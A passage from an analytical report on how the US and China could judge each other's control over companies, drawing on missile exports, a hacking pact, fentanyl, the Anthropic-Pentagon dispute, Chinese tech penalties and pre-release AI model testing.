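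Two years after the rejection, DeSutter accused China of keeping a biological weapons programme and proposed a dialogue between the two governments as the remedy. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby (CBW Magazine, 2025) think that a stronger biological treaty is unlikely soon, but that any future attempt will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

### Missile exporters: unable or unwilling?

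In the 1990s American officials repeatedly found that Chinese companies had sold missile technology that Beijing had promised to withhold. The officials wanted to know whether Beijing was unable to stop the companies or unwilling to. They could offer to help train its customs officers if it was unable, but such help would be useless if it was unwilling, and then only pressure might work.

One of the best-known exporters was the China North Industries Corporation (NORINCO), a large defence company. NORINCO is state-owned rather than private, yet Americans disagreed about whether Beijing controlled even this company.

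The trade had official origins. In late 1979 China's cabinet told its ministries to start selling surplus arms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Later, Beijing made a series of promises to restrain it, which DeSutter described in her testimony:

| Years | American pressure | Beijing's promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1992 | Sanctions on two exporters over missiles for Pakistan | To follow an international set of limits on missile exports | M-11 missiles went to Pakistan, and Beijing said the limits did not cover them |
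| 1993–1994 | Sanctions on an exporter and the aerospace ministry | Not to transfer missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | Sales to Pakistan continued, and Iran and Syria received help |
| 2000–2002 | Negotiations, with an offer to waive sanctions | Not to help any country build nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export rules | Another shipment to Pakistan, new sanctions, then the rules in August 2002 |

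DeSutter welcomed the published rules, but they changed her estimate very little. The control list left out an advanced ingredient of rocket fuel, and the rules didn't specifically prohibit the export of a complete missile factory or give officials criteria for approving a sale. More importantly, she saw little sign that anyone was enforcing the rules at the border. Publishing them was weak evidence of control, since Beijing could have done so even if it couldn't make NORINCO obey.

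She asked China to publicise its enforcement, which would be more convincing. Beijing found this difficult because it denied that the offences had taken place, so it could hardly announce that it had punished anyone for them. The foreign ministry said an investigation had found that NORINCO had not helped the Iranian projects in question. In another company's case, Chinese officials denied everything in public but were more forthcoming later in private, so an outsider might have underestimated what American diplomats had learned.

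DeSutter thought imperfect enforcement could not fully explain the sensitive sales by Chinese companies, because there were so many and the United States had evidence that Beijing had blocked some other exports. The number of sales is weaker evidence than it seems, because an understaffed customs service would also let many shipments through. She admitted that the United States did not know how much the Chinese authorities knew about the companies' activities. Better evidence would have been a sale that Beijing knew about, could have stopped and allowed anyway.

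American sanctions made the record harder to interpret. In May 2003 Washington barred NORINCO from US government contracts and banned imports of its goods, and it sanctioned the company again in July. If NORINCO had then stopped selling to Iran, it might have done so for fear of losing American customers, so Washington could not have treated the change as evidence of Beijing's authority. The penalties may have been too small to stop the sales. *Chinese Weapons Proliferation Threat a Major U.S. Concern* reports that Gary Milhollin, an expert on weapons proliferation, said in 2005 that NORINCO must have decided its profits from Iran would more than cover its American losses. President George W. Bush's administration sanctioned Chinese entities on 20 occasions, penalizing some entities repeatedly, according to the Congressional Research Service (2011).

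Pressure worked better on the government than on the companies. DeSutter pointed out that Beijing was under sanctions or the threat of them when it made each of its promises from 1992 to 2000 and when it published its rules in 2002. China also significantly reduced its nuclear and missile transfers during the 1990s. But nearly two decades after DeSutter's testimony, Lincy (2021), in *Valerie Lincy Testimony*, told the same commission that entities in China were still a source of nuclear and missile goods for countries of concern.

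American analysts also used the companies' behaviour to judge China's wider aims. Pinkston (2005), in *Testimony of Daniel A. Pinkston*, listed export controls among the indicators of whether China accepted the existing international order or meant to challenge it. Under that approach, if an overworked customs officer missed a shipment, the lapse could count as evidence of hostility.

### The hacking agreement of 2015

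By 2013 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking into companies' networks to steal trade secrets for Chinese competitors. Some of the hackers were soldiers, but others were contractors, criminals or nationalist volunteers. It was unclear which of them took orders from Beijing and whether Beijing could restrain the rest.

Washington raised the pressure in May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* recounts that in the summer of 2015 news reports suggested sanctions were next, and Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a very senior Party official, to negotiate. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. The word "knowingly" left open the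 old question about exporters, since a government could keep this promise while hackers it had not noticed went on stealing.

Before the summit, American officials had tested Beijing by giving it a list of suspected hackers. They told the Chinese to "round them up," according to a source quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Chinese government complies with US request, arrests hackers*, which relayed a *Washington Post* report. China arrested several people and did not publicise the arrests.

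Brookings' *Does America want China arresting hackers?* called the arrests the first real Chinese action on American complaints about commercial spying. Chinese police had arrested about 15,000 people for online crime that summer, but the victims in those cases were Chinese. Krebs on Security (2015) noted that Beijing had arrested hackers under American pressure before. The secrecy mattered less than it might seem because the intended audience was the American government, which had written the list.

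The arrests would have been easy to stage, however. Brookings warned that hackers for hire would make convenient scapegoats for a much larger operation. In December 2015 it emerged that, before the summit, China had arrested people it blamed for stealing records from the US government's personnel office. It is unclear whether these were the same people. *China Claims OPM Hack was "Criminal"; Arrests Hackers It Says were Responsible* (Poplin, 2015) reported that American officials could not confirm their guilt, and that one official said China had a history of arresting people for things they had not done. A public trial with technical evidence would have been more convincing, and the Obama administration was waiting to see whether there would be one.

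The best evidence about behaviour came from FireEye, a private company. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked in China's interest. Of these, 182 were on American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that FireEye documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

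But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. FireEye considered the agreement only one of several causes. The others included the publicity after it exposed a PLA hacking unit in 2013, the American charges, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. His campaign against corruption had also made it riskier for soldiers to use military computers for private gain.

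This objection is a good reason to give the agreement less credit, but a weaker reason to doubt Chinese control. If hacking fell because Xi had brought unruly units under central command, he had gained the kind of control that the Americans doubted. But he had gained it mostly over soldiers, so an American analyst would learn less from the fall in hacking about his control over contractors and criminals.

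FireEye's count is also limited because it came from the company's own customers and monitoring, so FireEye could not distinguish hackers who had stopped from those who had become harder to detect. Thirteen groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan in the nine months after the agreement. FireEye found no coordinated change in how the groups behaved and doubted that they all received the same degree of state direction.

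In June 2016 security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since the agreement but that China was violating it, the South China Morning Post reported. Violations were hard to prove, however, and CNAS (2018), a Washington research group, found few intrusions since 2015 that clearly broke the agreement's vague terms.

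Segal and Laskai suggest two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. Beijing may have planned all along to move the work from PLA units to more skilled spies who were less likely to be caught. Or it may have lost interest in keeping its promise once the Trump administration began restricting Chinese trade and investment. Both explanations assume that Beijing can increase or reduce much of the hacking. If either is right, the Americans had more reason to doubt that Xi would keep using his control for their benefit than to doubt that he had it.

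### Fentanyl after May 2019

Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic painkiller that has killed very large numbers of American drug users. Chinese chemists supplied much of it by post. In 2016 and 2017, 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American officers seized from shipments to the United States came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

Beijing had been banning variants of fentanyl one at a time. By early 2019 it controlled 25 of them and two precursors, chemicals used to make the drug. *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported American data showing that seizures of a variant in the United States fell after China banned it. These declines are limited evidence of Beijing's control over producers, even though American officers recorded them and they happened more than once, because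 obeying a ban took little effort. A chemist could change a few atoms and go on selling a variant that was still legal.

China closed this loophole on 1 May 2019 by controlling all fentanyl-type drugs as a class. American officials had good reasons to doubt that this would make much difference. China had an estimated 400,000 or more producers and distributors of chemicals and medicines, too few inspectors, and local officials who were reluctant to close a growing business, according to a report in the Lincoln Daily News. Chinese customs had stopped fewer than half a dozen fentanyl-related shipments in 2016 and 2017. Some companies kept "shadow factories" to show inspectors while they made their drugs elsewhere, according to evidence published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. But some American officials who worked with the Chinese police believed that Beijing was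 committed to a crackdown.

The ban worked better than the pessimists expected. The State Department wrote in March 2025 that officers had found almost no fentanyl entering the United States directly from China since 2019. Some shipments may have escaped detection, but that can hardly explain such a large drop from a 97 per cent share. The ban is the clearest success among the four cases, and American officers could measure its effect without asking for access to Chinese factories.

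The trade survived because Chinese companies switched to selling the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and criminal groups in Mexico made the drug. Conduit Street's *China Bans All Fentanyl Variants to Help Stem Tide of Drugs* (2019) reports that a White House spokesman pointed out at the time that the ban did not cover every precursor. American deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 77,695 in the 12 months from July 2022 to June 2023, about four years after the ban. An official who judged Chinese control by the number of parcels would have been impressed, even though deaths had not fallen.

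Washington then began complaining about precursors instead. In February 2025 it put an extra 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, saying that Beijing had failed to stop the suppliers. Beijing replied that tariffs had badly damaged cooperation against drugs, but it also tightened its controls. By June 2025 it had imposed controls on every fentanyl precursor on the international list. In November it restricted exports of 13 precursors to North America, and it added other chemicals around the time of Trump's meetings with Xi in May and September 2026. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) thinks that some Chinese companies have become reluctant to supply controlled precursors and that many producers in Mexico may be struggling to get some of them.

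Beijing's adding chemicals to its control lists around summits suggests that it can act quickly when it gains something. It is harder to tell whether it can make thousands of small companies obey. The State Department calls Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque" and complains that Beijing has often failed to act against companies selling chemicals that are not on the lists. Chinese officials may lack the legal authority to punish some of those sales, which would be a different problem from failing to enforce a ban. Americans are also less able to check Chinese enforcement because the DEA closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024.

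### From factories and parcels to software

American customs officers could check China's fentanyl ban by opening parcels, and FireEye could count break-ins on its customers' networks, both without Beijing's permission. An American laboratory can likewise test a Chinese AI model once it is on sale or free to download. A model that a company has trained but not released leaves no such evidence abroad, so a rival cannot easily check that firms are holding models back, as a limit on releases would require.

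Chemical factories are easier to count because they don't move, and a stockpile large enough to matter in a war requires tonnes of chemicals. Large data centres also have fixed locations and use a lot of electricity, so declarations of AI chips are the closest counterpart to declarations of chemical plants. However, a company can use the same chips to train a dangerous model one week and to answer customers' questions the next. A finished model is a file, and an employee could copy it to another country without anything passing through customs.

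The hacking and drug cases counted as successes, at least for a time, because the number of break-ins or drug parcels fell steeply. A steep fall in violations would not be enough for a rule against publishing the parameters of dangerous models, because a single violation would defeat the rule's purpose.

AI companies also resemble biotechnology companies more than chemical manufacturers in what they could lose from an inspection. Their most valuable property may be a model that a visitor could steal on a small drive, and they would probably resist foreign inspectors as the drug companies did. If the White House gave in, China would be unable to tell whether the US government could have overruled the companies.

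A rule on AI would also need broad wording. A ban on a named model could prompt companies to release a slightly different one with the same abilities, just as bans on single fentanyl variants led producers to make new variants. A rule about what a model can do would be closer to the 2019 class ban, although chemists can identify a fentanyl-type molecule far more reliably than anyone can measure a model's ability to hack. Companies might still sell the equivalent of precursors, such as a harmless-looking model and separate software that makes it dangerous.

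## Penalties on firms that refuse the government

When a government and one of its companies quarrel in public, foreign officials can see who wins. Suppose Beijing tells the Hangzhou start-up to shelve its hacking model, the start-up puts it on sale anyway, and Beijing punishes the start-up. As with any evidence of control, American officials can learn from this only if they can see both the order and the refusal.

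The penalty has to be lawful, in the sense that Beijing could use it again on the next company. A penalty that a court cancels after six months won't deter other companies for long. Chinese courts rarely overrule the central government, so in China it matters more whether the regulator used a published power or improvised one than whether the penalty would survive in court.

Finally, the start-up has to take the model off sale, and outsiders have to be able to check that it did. If the company can afford to pay the fine and keep selling, the penalty doesn't show that the government controls it.

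Neither government is known to have imposed a penalty like this over the release of an AI model. In the best-known American case, the company refused very publicly and did not comply. Companies complied much more in the Chinese cases, but hardly any of them had first refused in public.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic fell out with the American military over how its Claude models could be used. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was unlikely because Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, as its chief executive pointed out in a public letter, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

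On 23 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Anthropic and demanded that it drop these limits, according to *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. The Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude and to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Washington had reserved for foreign adversaries. It also threatened to force the company to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

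The next day Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave existing users six months to phase it out, as China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

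The formal designation followed on 3 March and covered much less than Hegseth had announced. In Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic told its customers that the label applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures in late March and struck them down on 27 August. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) sets out her reasons. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand and had gone beyond the contracting law it relied on. She concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'". An under secretary wrote the official justification,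 a four-page memorandum, after the government had taken two of the three measures. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could still get into its models once the military had them, which the government later abandoned.

Her judgment cancelled Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out Trump's instruction. It left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

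Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, when a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Two of the three judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks, and that the company's good intentions made no difference, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's honest enforcement of its own restrictions as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

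Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but other agencies may buy Claude.

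A Chinese official could have followed nearly all of this in the newspapers and would have found it hard to believe that the two sides had staged it. But Anthropic still had restrictions in Claude when the appeals court ruled, and it had spent the summer preparing to go public. In the earlier invented example, the Chinese analyst's belief in strong American control fell after a firm defied the government and was punished. In Anthropic's case, the defiance continued despite the penalty, which is even weaker evidence of control.

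The government had mostly shown that it could stop being a customer, which any large buyer can do. Hegseth went much further when he tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, but Lin struck that part down. Using the Defense Production Act would have been a harder test, because a court might have had to decide whether the government can make an AI company change its product. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Hegseth proposed using the Act only days before he blacklisted Anthropic.

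American officials also contradicted one another. After Lin's ruling, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together", and a day later the Pentagon's research chief insisted that the company was still a supply-chain risk. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* adds that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos, and that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July. Lin had already suspended the president's ban by then, so the commission's orders are not evidence that it defied him. Lin cited the NSA's reported use of Mythos as a reason to doubt that officials really feared sabotage.

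Besides singling out a critic, the government was trying to remove a company's safeguards. To show that it could hold back a dangerous model, a government would have to win a dispute in which it wanted to impose restrictions and the company resisted.

The penalty may have worked better on other companies than on Anthropic. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials told the court much the same, and warned that developers might stop building safeguards that the Pentagon dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). If they are right, the government has gained some control, but a rival would have trouble seeing it, because the next company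 would give in before any public dispute. OpenAI's quick deal may be an early example, although OpenAI also had a commercial reason to take a competitor's place.

### How Chinese commentators read the dispute

Many Chinese commentators thought the state had won almost as soon as the dispute began. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026), a survey by a Washington research group, found several who argued that companies can choose whether to work with the military but can't dictate how it uses their technology. They thought Anthropic had helped cause its own trouble by telling the US government for years that AI was vital to national security, which led the government to conclude that AI was too important to leave to Anthropic.

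Other commentators saw disorder. One Chinese outlet wrote of "chaos at the heart of US tech governance". The state-affiliated outlet The Paper presented the affair as a conflict between Silicon Valley and Washington, and noted that more than 550 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. According to ChinaTalk, the most common reading was that the rift had exposed a basic instability in American AI. Many Chinese observers thought their own country had settled years ago whether a company can limit what the army does with its products, since no Chinese company claims that it can.

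Someone can hold both views. The business outlet TMTPost predicted an open fight between Washington and Silicon Valley and also expected idealistic companies to lose. But the two views lead to different doubts about an agreement. A Chinese official who thinks the state always wins will believe that Washington could hold back a model and will mainly doubt that it wants to. One who sees disorder will wonder whether an order from Washington would survive the next lawsuit or quarrel between departments.

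Both surveys date from the first weeks of the dispute, and later events count against the idea that the state always wins. Some commentators also supported that idea with weak evidence. They took Anthropic's decision in February to weaken its policy on pausing the training of dangerous models as a victory of the state over company ethics, but the Pentagon's demands were about a separate matter, how the military could use Claude.

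This commentary is also at least partly propaganda. The Atlantic Council points out that presenting American AI governance as chaotic suits Beijing. Many of the writers also enjoyed Anthropic's difficulties. The company had long pressed Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and on the day of Hegseth's summons it accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its models on an industrial scale. Officials in Beijing may believe what these writers say, but their private estimate could be more careful.

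They know that Anthropic won in San Francisco, because Xinhua reported it the next day in a short and fairly neutral article. Lin's reasons would not defeat every American order to an AI company. A government that held a hearing first, relied on a suitable law and had a real safety concern would avoid most of the faults she found. A careless reader might still conclude that no such order can survive in court.

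### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

China's most famous penalties on technology companies did not concern frontier AI. Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded, planned to start trading its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 after raising about $34 billion, a world record for a share offering. On 24 October Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Regulators called him in on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing there and Ant halted the one in Hong Kong.

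Stopping Ant's share sale after investors had ordered their shares resembles stopping an AI company two days before it launches a model. Ant obeyed at an enormous loss, and anyone could see that the shares did not trade. Regulators had good reasons to worry about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of loans while putting up little of its own money. But the case is weaker evidence because nobody outside the government can tell how much those reasons mattered and how much the insult in Ma's speech did.

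In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba, the internet company Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. The fine was 4 per cent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, and the company accepted it publicly. Six months later the regulator fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for similar conduct, which makes it less likely that the Alibaba case was only about Ma.

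The ride-hailing company Didi came closest to refusing. It sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021, although the CAC had reportedly suggested that it delay the sale until it had checked its data security. Within days the CAC opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the next month the CAC fined the company 8.03 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion.

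If those reports are right, Didi ignored a warning and Beijing punished it for doing so. But the warning was private and may have been vague, so an outsider can't be sure that Didi knew it was disobeying. The CAC also failed to prevent a share sale that it disliked, even though Didi had announced the sale in advance. It could undo much of the damage afterwards by pushing Didi to delist from New York.

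### The chips that Chinese firms could not buy

Beijing's instructions about Nvidia chips are better evidence about AI companies, because the companies needed the chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In January 2026 Washington began allowing some sales of the H200, a much more capable chip. American officials approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing kept most of the chips out.

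In July Chinese officials told several companies they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s if they applied and explained how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000, less than half of what the companies had asked for, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each. Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* reports that Washington had cleared Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 each.

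Beijing wanted Chinese developers to go without Nvidia chips so that Chinese chipmakers would have customers. Obeying was hard because most developers still need Nvidia chips to train new models, though they increasingly use Chinese chips to run finished ones.

An American analyst can check the result in the accounts of Nvidia, an American company with a strong interest in the sales. On 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. She added that it was no longer shipping any, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

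The accounts have gaps. Sales of $2.4 billion are far from a complete boycott, and Kress did not explain why shipments had stopped. Chinese companies also lost less than the number of waiting chips suggests. Beijing allowed them to use H200s in Hong Kong, though data centres there are short of space and electricity. Leading Chinese laboratories had also found a way to use Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips outside China, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*.

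A more serious limitation is that chips are physical goods, which China can stop at customs. Beijing could have kept those 600,000 chips in Hong Kong even if every company in China had been ready to ignore it. The 2025 instruction to stop ordering is better evidence of obedience, because it depended on what the companies did. No company is known to have openly refused it, so Beijing didn't have to show what it would do to one that did.

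### Meta's purchase of Manus

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was paying more than $2 billion for Manus, a start-up whose AI agent can carry out long tasks such as market research and coding. Manus's founders started it in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, but it still had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Meta insisted that the purchase was legal and soon built Manus's technology into some of its products.

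Chinese regulators began to review Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January 2026, and in March they barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered both companies to undo the deal. A person familiar with Beijing's thinking told the *Financial Times* that a completed deal is hard to reverse and that the order was mainly a warning to others and a source of leverage before Trump met Xi, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

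Meta and Manus did separate, however. By June Meta had cut Manus's links to its operations and data, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", as quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Some Manus users stood to lose their data.

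This is the best evidence among the Chinese cases that Beijing can make firms outside China obey it. A Singapore company and its American buyer, Meta, both followed an order from Beijing even though doing so hurt them. But Beijing had unusual leverage, because two of the company's founders could not leave China and Meta sells a great deal of advertising to Chinese exporters. It would have less leverage over a laboratory whose staff and customers were all abroad.

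Manus seems to have been the first target of a wider policy. Beijing has reportedly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance that they need approval before taking American capital. The policy is meant to keep Chinese technology under Chinese control, and there is no sign that Beijing thought Manus's agent was dangerous.

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Did the firm refuse openly? | Could outsiders see it comply? | Was it singled out? | What the government wanted |
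|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | It did not comply | Yes | Military use of Claude without the company's limits |
| Ant, 2020 | No, but its founder criticised regulators | Yes | Probably | Less financial risk |
| Alibaba, 2021 | No | Partly | No, Meituan paid too | More competition |
| Didi, 2021–2022 | Perhaps, in private | Yes | Unclear | Data security |
| Nvidia chips, 2025–2026 | No | Mostly, from Nvidia's sales | No | Customers for Chinese chipmakers |
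| Manus, 2026 | No, but Meta defended the deal | Yes | At first | Technology kept in China |

### Does the power to punish show the power to restrain?

Punishment restrains companies when they expect it and fear it. A company that cares only about money will disobey if it expects to gain more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose a laboratory expects to earn an extra $4 billion by releasing a model early, and puts the chance of a fine as large as Alibaba's, about $2.8 billion, at 60 per cent. The expected fine is about $1.7 billion, so the laboratory releases the model early, as it would even if the fine were certain.

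Taking away what a firm gains by refusing works better than fining it. Didi could absorb a fine of 8 billion yuan more easily than the disappearance of its app from Chinese phones for more than a year. The order to Meta worked in the same way, because Meta couldn't keep Manus by paying a fine. Rivals should therefore look more at whether a government can take a product off the market than at the size of its fines.

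Even this would come too late for a model whose parameters are already public. The Ant case is more encouraging because the authorities acted before the shares traded. But Ant needed a stock exchange to sell its shares, and the exchange did what the regulators wanted, whereas a laboratory can publish a model's parameters from an office computer.

In all these cases the government could also easily find out what the company was doing. Ant had published a prospectus, Meta had announced its purchase, and Anthropic had posted its refusal on its website. American analysts can reasonably conclude that Beijing is good at stopping things it knows about, but they have learned very little about whether it would notice a secret training run. Chinese analysts have likewise learned very little about whether Washington would notice one.

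The chip case is the best evidence of how long a government will hold back its AI companies when doing so hurts them in the race with a rival. For months, Beijing kept its laboratories from getting chips they wanted, which is more than Washington has ever asked of an American laboratory. In August it began to let in small batches so that its leading developers could keep up with American models such as Mythos 5. An American negotiator could take this as evidence that Beijing can restrain its AI companies, but also as a reason to doubt that it would keep doing so while American companies were pulling ahead.

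## Government testing before a model is released

A government that tests a model before release can act while the only copies are still on the company's computers. Punishing the company does little good once thousands of people have downloaded the model. American and Chinese officials both do some pre-release testing, so each side could learn how well the other controls its AI firms by watching what happens to the models.

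### What a test would have to include

Suppose an American company has built a powerful hacking model, and Chinese officials want to know whether Washington could delay its release. For a test to show this, the law would have to require the company to submit the model. Government testers would need proper access, including to a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Before testing, officials would announce what result counts as too dangerous. They could delay the release if the model crossed that threshold, and they would publish their decision.

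A government with disobedient firms could still do most of this. It could pass the law, and companies might submit their models anyway, because doing so takes only a few weeks of staff time and earns the government's goodwill. Access shows that officials know about the models they receive, but not that they would notice one that a company withheld. Catching a company that had skipped the test would be better evidence of what officials know.

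A voluntary test shows that a company is willing to cooperate, but a forced delay hurts the company and so is stronger evidence that the government controls it. If a company had announced a March launch and had to wait until June because the testers objected, Chinese officials would have evidence of the government's authority over it. They might suspect some other motive if the government had not fixed the threshold in advance, and without publication they might never learn that the government had caused the delay.

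A long run of passes can be evidence that a government has weak control over its AI firms. Suppose a Chinese official thinks that one frontier model in ten is dangerous enough to delay. He expects a government with strong control to delay all of these, and a government with weak control to delay only one in a hundred of all frontier models. Washington then announces that twenty models in a row have passed. The chance of this is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰) under strong control and about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰) under weak control. The likelihood ratio of strong to weak control is about 0.15, so the official should become more doubtful that Washington has strong control.

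The rival government would draw a different conclusion if it thought that companies were fixing their models before the test because they expected to fail otherwise. The testers could help it judge this by publishing how many models they had sent back for changes.

### American testing without a power to delay

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Its parent institute, NIST, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale,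 test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the wider cooperation was meant to let CAISI examine unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed. If so, the testers would have had good access, but only because the companies agreed to give it.

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments. In June White House officials told it to stop publishing them and to take down the May announcement, though testing continued internally, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times. OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve CAISI's power, which suggests that CAISI's tests did not hurt the company much. AI analysts thought companies might worry more about national-security officials, who could judge a model risky and slow its release. Moving the tests to the security agencies could therefore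 strengthen the government's control while making that control harder for a rival to see.

The centre has also been short of money and leadership. The White House asked one director to resign within days of his starting in April, and his replacement left after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre, now called CAISSI, had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and still no permanent head. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A Chinese analyst could reasonably wonder whether the same people would still be testing models a year later.

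Trump set up a second route for testing on 2 June, in Executive Order 14409. He had recently backed away from an earlier order on AI safety (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These might include companies that run power grids or other critical infrastructure.

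The 30 days come before the partners' early access, so the public launch may be much later. But the government can't use this period to block a release, because the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permission for releasing a model. If the NSA found that a model could break into banks, officials could ask the developer to wait, but under this order the developer could refuse.

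The order may still prepare the way for stronger measures. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as voluntary in form but significant in the institutions it builds. A government that planned to make tests compulsory would need a benchmark and people to run it, so a Chinese analyst could treat this work as a reducible cost that makes a later promise easier to keep. The analyst can't see much of the work, though, because the benchmark is classified.

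The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models cross it. Officials could then quietly move the threshold to suit a favoured company. The article proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. This might reassure American companies, but it would reassure Beijing less, because these centres already work for the Pentagon.

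### The framework that nobody outside can read

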